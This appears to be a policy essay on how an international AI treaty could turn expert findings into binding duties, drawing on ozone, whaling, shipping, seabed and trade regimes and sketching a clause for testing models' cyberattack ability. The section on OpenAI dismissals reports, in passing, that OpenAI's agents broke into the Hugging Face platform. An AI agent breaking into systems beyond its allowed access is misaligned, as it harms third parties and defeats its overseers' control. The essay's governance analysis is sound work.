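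In return, governments find it harder to dispute conclusions they have approved themselves, though they can still resist them. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate conference "welcome" the report.

The procedure is also slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and describes approval as increasingly difficult. A panel that started a cycle that long when GPT-4 was released in March 2023 would finish in 2029 at the earliest. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. He writes that the bloc wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the new AI panel and more say in nominating its experts,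 while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

### Recruiting votes in the whaling commission

The International Whaling Commission is open to any state and gives each member one vote, so a state that expects to lose can recruit new members to vote with it. Opponents of whaling did this first, or at least benefited from it. Most of the states that joined between 1976 and 1982 were wealthy countries without a whaling industry, and their votes helped produce the three-quarters majority for the ban on commercial whaling. Membership then grew from 40 states in 1991 to 70 in 2006, which mostly helped the whaling side. Mongolia and Mali, for example, are landlocked, but both joined and voted with Japan.

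Critics have long accused Japan of paying for such support with aid. In 2000 a former minister in Dominica said that Japan was paying the island's membership dues, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*. Dominica's commissioner denied that aid influenced its vote. In Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), a Japanese official points out that Japan gave anti-whaling India 187 times as much aid as it gave St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported whaling. But India had roughly 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received about fifty times as much per person. The per-person figure is also weak evidence, because small islands often receive a lot of aid for their size.

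A better test is whether aid changes when a country changes sides. *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel 2015) matched votes from 1991 to 2006 with aid from Japan and from three large anti-whaling donors, the United States, Britain and France. After a country joined the whaling bloc, Japanese aid rose by about $9 per person in the first year and another $9 in the second, then stayed at that level. Aid from the other three fell by about $19 per person. Comparing the two sets of donors helps rule out explanations that would affect all aid alike, such as a country becoming poorer or more open to the world.

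Japanese aid rose only after countries had joined the bloc, which is consistent with a reward. But aid from the anti-whaling donors had started falling before countries switched, so the later cuts may not have been punishment. The countries may have turned to Japan because they were already losing money elsewhere. The study is also correlational, so something else could have both improved a country's relations with Japan and changed its vote. A few small Caribbean islands account for much of the Japanese result. For Dominica, with about 70,000 people, $18 per person is only about $1.3 million a year.

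Miller and Dolsak (2007), in *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, examined the same question using only Japanese aid. When Dippel repeated that study and a similar one from 2009, neither result held up under standard controls for lasting differences between countries. The 2015 evidence is stronger, but it shows only that vote-buying is probable. There is clearer evidence that some officials were willing to sell their votes. In 2010 undercover journalists offered money for anti-whaling votes and filmed officials from six developing countries negotiating for bribes, as AP (2010) reported.

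The two-thirds rule limited what the whaling bloc could achieve by recruiting votes. The bloc won a symbolic declaration by a simple majority in 2006 but never came close to ending the ban. In 2011 the commission also began requiring members to pay their dues by bank transfer from a government account, which makes it harder for another state to pay a member's dues in secret.

Governments with recruited votes can also ignore scientists without having to influence them. The commission's scientific committee spent years developing and testing a formula for safe whaling limits, similar to the later one for bluefin tuna. The committee recommended it unanimously, but in 1993 the commission declined to adopt it. Many members opposed whaling altogether, and some wanted to agree on an inspection system first. The committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest, asking what the point of a scientific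 committee was if governments treated its unanimous advice with contempt. The commission accepted the formula in principle a year later but has never used it to set commercial whaling limits.

### Who can judge an AI company?

AI companies are in a stronger position than CFC makers were, because they employ many of the leading experts and own much of the computing power that independent researchers need. Only the developer of a closed model can supply a version without safeguards, so even a government institute needs the company's cooperation to run the most informative tests. Companies also decide what outsiders may publish, as when Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's public reviews.

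The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel work mainly for large American technology companies. In the negotiations, governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of such companies, but they left its working rules vague. The four members may have more influence than their number suggests if colleagues depend on them to explain how the newest systems work. So far their employers have had little to gain from influencing the panel, because its findings impose no duties.

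The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for its Scientific Panel. Members must be independent of any AI provider, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publish a declaration of interests. This keeps company staff from voting on alerts, but members may still have ties to companies, which fund a great deal of academic AI research. Excluding company staff also makes the panel more dependent on documents that the companies supply.

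### The dismissals at OpenAI

Company employees may be the only people who know that a document is misleading or incomplete. A 2026 dispute at OpenAI showed how vulnerable they can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform, the company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

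*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Kelvin Chan, Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe the violations.

Korbak said the company had told him it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter from the three, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about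 safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. Both could be partly true, because an employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule and colleagues can still conclude that it is risky to talk to evaluators. In either case, OpenAI wrote the rule, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. If a treaty's inspectors relied on company staff for information, the company would have the same power over those staff. Negotiators could reduce that power by listing in the treaty what employees may tell inspectors and by having an outsider judge alleged breaches. Companies would still need a way to punish real leaks, such as passing training methods to a rival.

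### Which safeguards have worked?

Publishing experts' interests is easy and would have prevented much of the suspicion in 2009, but it does not reduce bias in their advice. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough. Fineberg told Cohen and Carter that disclosure is not enough when an expert's judgement influences policy.

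Recusal, in which an expert with a conflict of interest leaves the discussion, works best when the conflict concerns a single case. An AI company's employee could leave while a technical body discusses that company's model. But a compute threshold affects every large developer, so recusal would remove all the industry experts at once. A contributor to WHO's 2004 guidance warned that excluding experts with conflicts could deprive decision-makers of important information. Barbara Mintzes, who studies drug promotion, suggested consulting them but keeping them off the committee that decides. This seems the best arrangement for AI, because the body can question the people who know most without giving them a vote.

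Fixed terms prevent the same few people from dominating a committee for decades, but there is little evidence that they change its advice. Renewable terms can make experts less independent of whoever renews them. A member of the EU panel whose two-year term is about to end might hesitate to support an alert that the Commission does not want. A single, longer term would avoid this, but the panel would lose experienced members.

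The ozone panels' rules require their reports to reflect minority views, and WHO published the split among its mpox advisers. Publishing dissent makes it harder for a chair or a government to hide a disagreement. But a company could also use its expert's dissent to make a solid finding look doubtful, so dissenters should have to give their evidence as well as their conclusion.

Independent funding for experts costs little compared with what is at stake. In 2004 the ozone treaty budgeted about $5,000 for each developing-country member to attend a meeting of the methyl bromide committee. Paying for the other 27 members at that rate would have added $135,000 per meeting. Testing AI models costs far more because of the computing power it requires. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe suggested a public research fund that drug companies would have to pay into, and AI developers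 could finance tests in the same way. The payments would have to be compulsory so that a developer could not stop them after an unwelcome result.

Of these safeguards, access to raw evidence has the best record. With the full data, reviewers of both influenza drugs could test the manufacturers' claims instead of trusting them. For AI, equivalent access would mean letting a technical body's own staff run tests on a model and read the complete logs, including those the developer will not publish. Each extra reader increases the risk of a leak. The body could limit that risk by having its staff work on the developer's premises, but they would need the right to choose which tests to run and which logs to open.

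## Which decision rules would suit an AI treaty?

Even an independent technical body will achieve little if one government can block its findings. Existing rules for turning findings into binding obligations differ in who decides, how many must agree, who can avoid the result and how long the process takes.

| Rule | Who makes the finding | Who decides | Majority | Exit | Time to effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
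| Ozone adjustments | Expert panels | All parties | Two-thirds, plus a majority of developing countries and of the others | Only by leaving the treaty | About a year from proposal |
| Atlantic tuna limits | Scientific committee | Member governments | Consensus in practice | Objection | About six months |
| Narcotics (1961) | WHO experts | 53 governments | More than half of those voting | None | On notice, about seven months after the experts met |
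| Psychotropic drugs (1971) | WHO experts | The same 53 | Two-thirds of all members | Partial, with reasons | 180 days after notice |
| Chemical weapons schedules | OPCW head and council | All parties | None if nobody objects, otherwise two-thirds | None | About 20 months in the only case |
| Stockholm pollutants | Review committee | All parties | Three-quarters of those voting | Opt-out within a year | One year after notice |
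| Rotterdam chemicals | Review committee | All parties | Consensus | None | Date set in each decision |
| Health emergencies | WHO's Director-General, with expert advice | The Director-General | None | States may ignore the advice | Two days at the fastest |
| EU alerts on AI models | 31 of 60 experts | AI Office | None | The Office may decline to act | Decision within two weeks |

Only the last two rules work within weeks, and neither automatically restricts anyone. Of the rules that bind every party, the 1961 drug treaty's has worked fastest in practice.

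### Default adoption in shipping, seabed mining and trade

Three other regimes let a decision stand unless enough governments reject it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted this method after a slower one failed. Governments amended the 1960 convention on safety at sea six times between 1966 and 1973, but none of the amendments gained enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*. Under the 1974 convention, a technical amendment normally counts as accepted after two years unless objections come from either more than a third of the parties or parties whose combined fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments can shorten the period to one year by a two-thirds vote, according to the text published by i-law, a legal database. Amendments now usually take effect within 18 to 24 months.

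This method, called tacit acceptance, was disputed in talks on a plan to make ships pay for greenhouse gas emissions. Governments approved a draft in April 2025 and met in October to adopt it. The United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring explicit acceptance instead, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, says in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that this would have made the starting date uncertain and probably much later. Governments never voted on that proposal, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Adoption needs two-thirds of the votes, so the same 57 states could have defeated the plan itself.

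A year later, governments still had not adopted it. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that they approved a weaker outline for further talks in December 2026. According to Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026), the IMO's head defended not forcing a vote, saying that a decision made at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification.

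The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining under the high seas, has a stronger default. Its expert commission reviews each company's plan of work. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* of the law of the sea convention requires a council of 36 states to approve any plan the commission recommends, unless two-thirds of those voting reject it. The votes to reject must include a majority in each of four chambers: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, exporters, and developing countries. If the council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

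The investors' chamber has only four members, so two of them could save a plan that the other 34 council members opposed. Because this default favours permission, an AI treaty that applied it to training runs would allow more training in a deadlock, while applying it to restrictions would have the opposite effect.

Governments have stalled seabed mining at an earlier stage, by not finishing the rules for commercial extraction. The 1994 agreement gives them two years to finish once a state with an interested company asks. After that, the council must consider and provisionally approve pending applications even if the rules are unfinished. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023. *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), from the Potsdam research institute RIFS, reports that negotiations will continue into 2027 and that the authority has not authorised any commercial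 mining.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the strongest default of the three. When a panel rules on a trade dispute, its report stands unless the losing side appeals or every member present, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Before 1995, the loser alone could block a report. But appointing appeal judges still requires consensus, and the United States blocked appointments until, in December 2019, the appeals body could no longer hear cases. A losing government can now stop a report from taking effect by appealing, because the appeals body cannot rule on it.

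In all three regimes, opponents found a stage that the default did not cover: the adoption vote, the missing rulebook or the appointment of judges. Drafters of an AI treaty should therefore include working thresholds from the start, let experts remain in office until governments agree on successors, and limit how long a procedural motion can delay a decision.

### What a veto does to the odds

Suppose 20 states consider a proposal and each agrees with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 agree is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A two-thirds rule requires 14 votes, and the proposal would fall short about three times in 100,000. The table shows the results for weaker support.

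| Chance that each state agrees | All 20 agree | At least 14 agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 36% | More than 99.99% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 91% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 61% |
| 60% | 0.004% | 25% |

In a treaty with 170 parties, consensus would succeed only 18% of the time even if each state were 99% likely to agree.

But states do not decide independently. Suppose ten of the 20 always vote together, and the group has a 95% chance of voting yes. That leaves 11 separate decisions, so consensus succeeds 57% of the time. The two-thirds rule fails about 5% of the time, more often than before, because the ten can block any proposal by themselves. Calculations that assume independence therefore underestimate how often consensus succeeds and overestimate how often majority voting does.

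The shipping vote shows that states can change position together. The United States campaigned against the plan between the April and October meetings in 2025. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework* reports that Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus supported the plan in April and abstained in October.

Default adoption helps most when governments do not respond. Suppose four of the 20 states lack the staff to assess a proposal, and each of the other 16 supports it with probability 0.8. If adoption requires the support of two-thirds of all members, 14 of those 16 must agree, and the chance of that is 35%. If the proposal is instead adopted unless more than a third of all members object, its chance of adoption is 97%, even though the states' views are the same.

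If 19 states are certain to agree to a proposal and one has a 30% chance of agreeing, the proposal will always pass under a two-thirds rule but only 30% of the time under consensus. Adoption doesn't guarantee compliance, though. If the one uncertain state hosts the leading AI companies, outvoting it may only persuade it to leave the treaty.

A double majority could reduce this danger by requiring separate majorities of host states and of all the others. Its effect would depend heavily on how hosts are defined. If only the United States and China qualified, each would have a veto, because a majority of two requires both. If there were five hosts, the other three could outvote them both. Weighting votes by AI chips, as the shipping rule does by tonnage, would probably give the United States a veto by itself, because it has more than half of the world's AI computing power.

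### How much changes in twelve months

If log-perplexity keeps falling at the recent rate METR calculated for OpenAI's models, a developer whose best model scored 0.76 at the start of a twelve-month procedure would have one at about 0.60 by the end. OpenAI's chief scientist expects major new capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and models would pass that range while governments were still processing the first finding.

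For a compute threshold, the more important figure is how much extra capability developers get from the same amount of computation. The table uses the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite. That estimate predates the recent acceleration, so the real gain may be larger.

| Delay | Procedure that takes about this long | Fall in log-perplexity | Gain from the same computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
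| 2 weeks | EU decision on an alert | 0.006 | 1.04 times |
| 7 months | Narcotics listing | 0.09 | 1.9 times |
| 12 months | Ozone adjustment | 0.16 | 3 times |
| 20 months | Chemical weapons listing | 0.26 | 6.2 times |

Governments can allow for the delay by starting with a lower limit. If they want to prevent the capability that 10²⁵ operations produce today, and need a year to change the limit, they should set it at about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If they also review the limit only once a year, up to two years could pass between a discovery and a new limit, so they should start at about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

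A treaty could also schedule reductions in its compute limit in advance. For example, it could cut the limit to a third of its previous level every January unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop the cut. The second CFC cut agreed in 1987 had this form. Experts would still have to advise whether the schedule was too fast or too slow, but permitted models would no longer become stronger every year if the parties deadlocked.

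### How strong should the evidence be?

Imposing a duty on a harmless model deprives its developer of sales and its customers of a useful product. Failing to restrict a dangerous model can do far more harm, and the ratio between the two harms determines how sure experts should be before they act.

Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the model is dangerous. Let F be the cost of a false trigger and B the net harm that the duty would prevent if the danger is real. Imposing the duty is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)F, which means:

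p > F / (F + B)

| Harm prevented, compared with the cost of a false trigger | Probability needed |
| --- | --- |
| One quarter | 80% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |

Suppose delaying a safe model for two months would cost $1 billion, while failing to delay a dangerous one would allow $19 billion in damage from cyberattacks. The delay is justified if there is more than a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. If permanently banning a safe model would cost $19 billion and the damage from a dangerous one were the same, a ban would need more than a 50% chance. The same test result could therefore justify a delay but not a ban, so a treaty should set a separate standard of proof for each duty. Cheap duties do not always need weaker evidence, because some, such as a duty to file a report, may prevent very little harm.

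Governments will disagree about how to weigh false triggers against missed ones, because most of the harm from a false trigger falls on the host state, while the harm from a missed one could fall anywhere. They would do better to agree on the required probability before anyone knows which AI model it will apply to, as the tuna commission did with the levels of risk it would accept.

The formula stops being useful when the possible harm is extreme. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable. Extinction makes B so large that the probability required to trigger restrictions may be too low for any test to rule out. Someone who accepts this would impose restrictions now and ask experts only when to lift them.

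### Should relaxing a limit be harder than tightening it?

Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), every adjustment needs the same majority, whether it tightens or loosens limits, and any party may adopt stricter limits on its own. The argument for making limits easier to tighten than to loosen in an AI treaty is that governments can lift a mistaken restriction but may be unable to recall a dangerous system once it exists.

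But requiring a higher majority to relax limits has a large drawback. Suppose 20 governments independently judge whether relaxing a limit is safe, and each is right 70% of the time.

| Votes needed to relax | Chance of approving an unsafe relaxation | Chance of blocking a safe one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 of 20 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| 14 of 20 | 0.03% | 39% |

The higher majority prevents about 1.7 mistaken relaxations in every 100 unsafe proposals, but blocks about 34 more in every 100 safe ones. If safe and unsafe proposals are equally common, the higher majority is worthwhile only if a mistaken relaxation does more than about 20 times as much harm as wrongly keeping a limit. That is plausible for the strongest systems but doubtful for an ordinary AI model used in business. The higher majority also gives less protection than the table shows if all 20 governments rely on the same misleading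 evidence from a company.

Finke would use a deadline instead. If after five years the parties had not agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A deadline is easy to verify and may make joining less frightening. But Finke acknowledges that developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the time preparing to expand, and the danger might not have diminished by the deadline.

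The seabed authority's rules suggest a better arrangement, in which the majority required depends on the expert advice. A relaxation that the technical body found safe would take effect unless two-thirds of governments rejected it. Without such a finding, relaxing the limits would require a two-thirds vote in favour. This would prevent a country that was behind in AI from keeping the limits in place by itself, as it could under a consensus rule. However, companies and governments would gain far more from changing the experts' recommendation, so this arrangement makes sense only with strong protection against capture.

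### From a test result to a duty

A clause on autonomous cyberattacks could combine several of these rules. Suppose a treaty applies to any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help in at least 10% of attempts. The developer would have to keep such a model off the market and protect the files needed to run it. The clause could work like this:

1. Before release, a government laboratory gives the model 22 attempts, and a single success counts as a positive result. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs in the UK institute's test, this would take about $3,700 in computing. The numerical tests for pollutants under the Stockholm Convention are the closest precedent. The likeliest failure is that developers learn the test, so the technical body should be able to replace the network without changing the 10% threshold.
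2. Within 14 days, two laboratories in other countries repeat the test, and a third decides if they disagree. The OPCW similarly sends samples from suspected chemical attacks to more than one laboratory. The home government might refuse to hand over a version of the model without safeguards. The treaty should treat a refusal as a positive result, or refusing would be the easiest way to escape the duty.
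3. By day 21, an expert panel votes by simple majority and publishes any dissent with its evidence. The EU panel supplies the majority rule, and the ozone panels already report minority views. This step is most likely to fail if a few members see the full evidence and the rest have to trust them.
4. A temporary measure starts the same day and lasts 60 days. The 1961 drug treaty allows controls during a review, though without an expiry date. A temporary measure would come too late if the developer had already published the model for anyone to download.
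5. By day 81, governments review the measure. It continues for a year unless two-thirds of them reject it, including a majority of the host states and a majority of the others. This reverses the effect of the seabed rule, so that deadlock preserves a restriction. Opponents might try to postpone the meeting, as they did in shipping, but postponement would leave the measure in force.
6. After that year, the measure ends unless governments confirm it by the same double majority. WHO's temporary recommendations also expire unless someone extends them. By then many other models may have the same ability, and restricting one of them would achieve little.
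7. The developer or its government can appeal on the ground that the experts exceeded their mandate, broke the procedure or treated a rival more favourably. The measure stays in force meanwhile, as drug controls do during a review. The likeliest failure is the one in trade, where a government blocked the appointment of judges.

The appeal has a recent precedent. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, describes the first case that companies have brought against the seabed authority before a special chamber of the law of the sea tribunal. The case concerns the legal limits of the authority's discretion. An AI tribunal would have to examine similar questions, but with evidence that might help someone carry out an attack.

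At the laboratory stage, the third laboratory is useful because it helps catch dangerous models that one of the first two misses. Suppose each laboratory correctly identifies 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If both repeat tests had to be positive, they would catch 81% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. With a third laboratory to settle disagreements, they would catch 97% and wrongly flag 2.8%. These figures assume that the laboratories' errors are independent. If all three used a network with the same hidden flaw, they could all make the same mistake.

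Each further step also creates another chance of missing a dangerous model. Suppose the first test catches 90% of them, the repeat tests catch 97% of those, the panel approves 95% of correct findings, and governments leave 95% of its decisions in place. Only about 79% of dangerous models would end up restricted. Drafters who add safeguards against false triggers should therefore require more sensitive early tests, or a short hold on release after the first positive result.

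The duty would arise within 21 days of the first result, but only if the test network already existed. The UK institute took five months to build its hardest test network, so the technical body would have to prepare new networks long before it needed them.

### If the United States or China refuses

Every step of this clause assumes that both leading countries have joined. Seabed mining shows what can happen when one stays out. The United States is not a party to the law of the sea convention and has begun licensing seabed mining itself, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules* reports that the seabed authority's members unanimously supported its exclusive right to regulate and discussed asking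 the tribunal for an advisory opinion, but neither response can make a non-member stop. An AI treaty without the United States would leave out the companies with the strongest models.

A member could also withdraw after an unwelcome finding. Many arms control treaties let a state leave over "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Finke recommends a similar right with four months' notice, which is how long the fastest builder took to finish a data centre. The right would let members respond if a country outside the treaty began to catch up. Under the sample clause, a state that gave notice on the day of the panel's vote would still be bound for the whole 60-day measure but could escape most of the following year.

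A longer notice period would prevent that, but it would make both countries less willing to join. A better compromise might be a limited right to object, like the one in the South Pacific fisheries body. A government could refuse the year-long measure only if it gave reasons, put equivalent protection in place and let a review panel examine both. If it refused without meeting those conditions, its rival would no longer have to obey comparable measures.

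The prospect of losing the rival's restraint would deter a government that feared the rival's models, but it would have much less effect on one that believed it was about to win the race. The United States might be in that position after a breakthrough, when the clause would matter most. China might prefer to remain a member but keep foreign laboratories from testing its models. The treaty could count a refusal to allow tests of a model as a positive result, which would put China in breach if it released the model anyway. The other members would still need trade or chip restrictions to penalize the breach.
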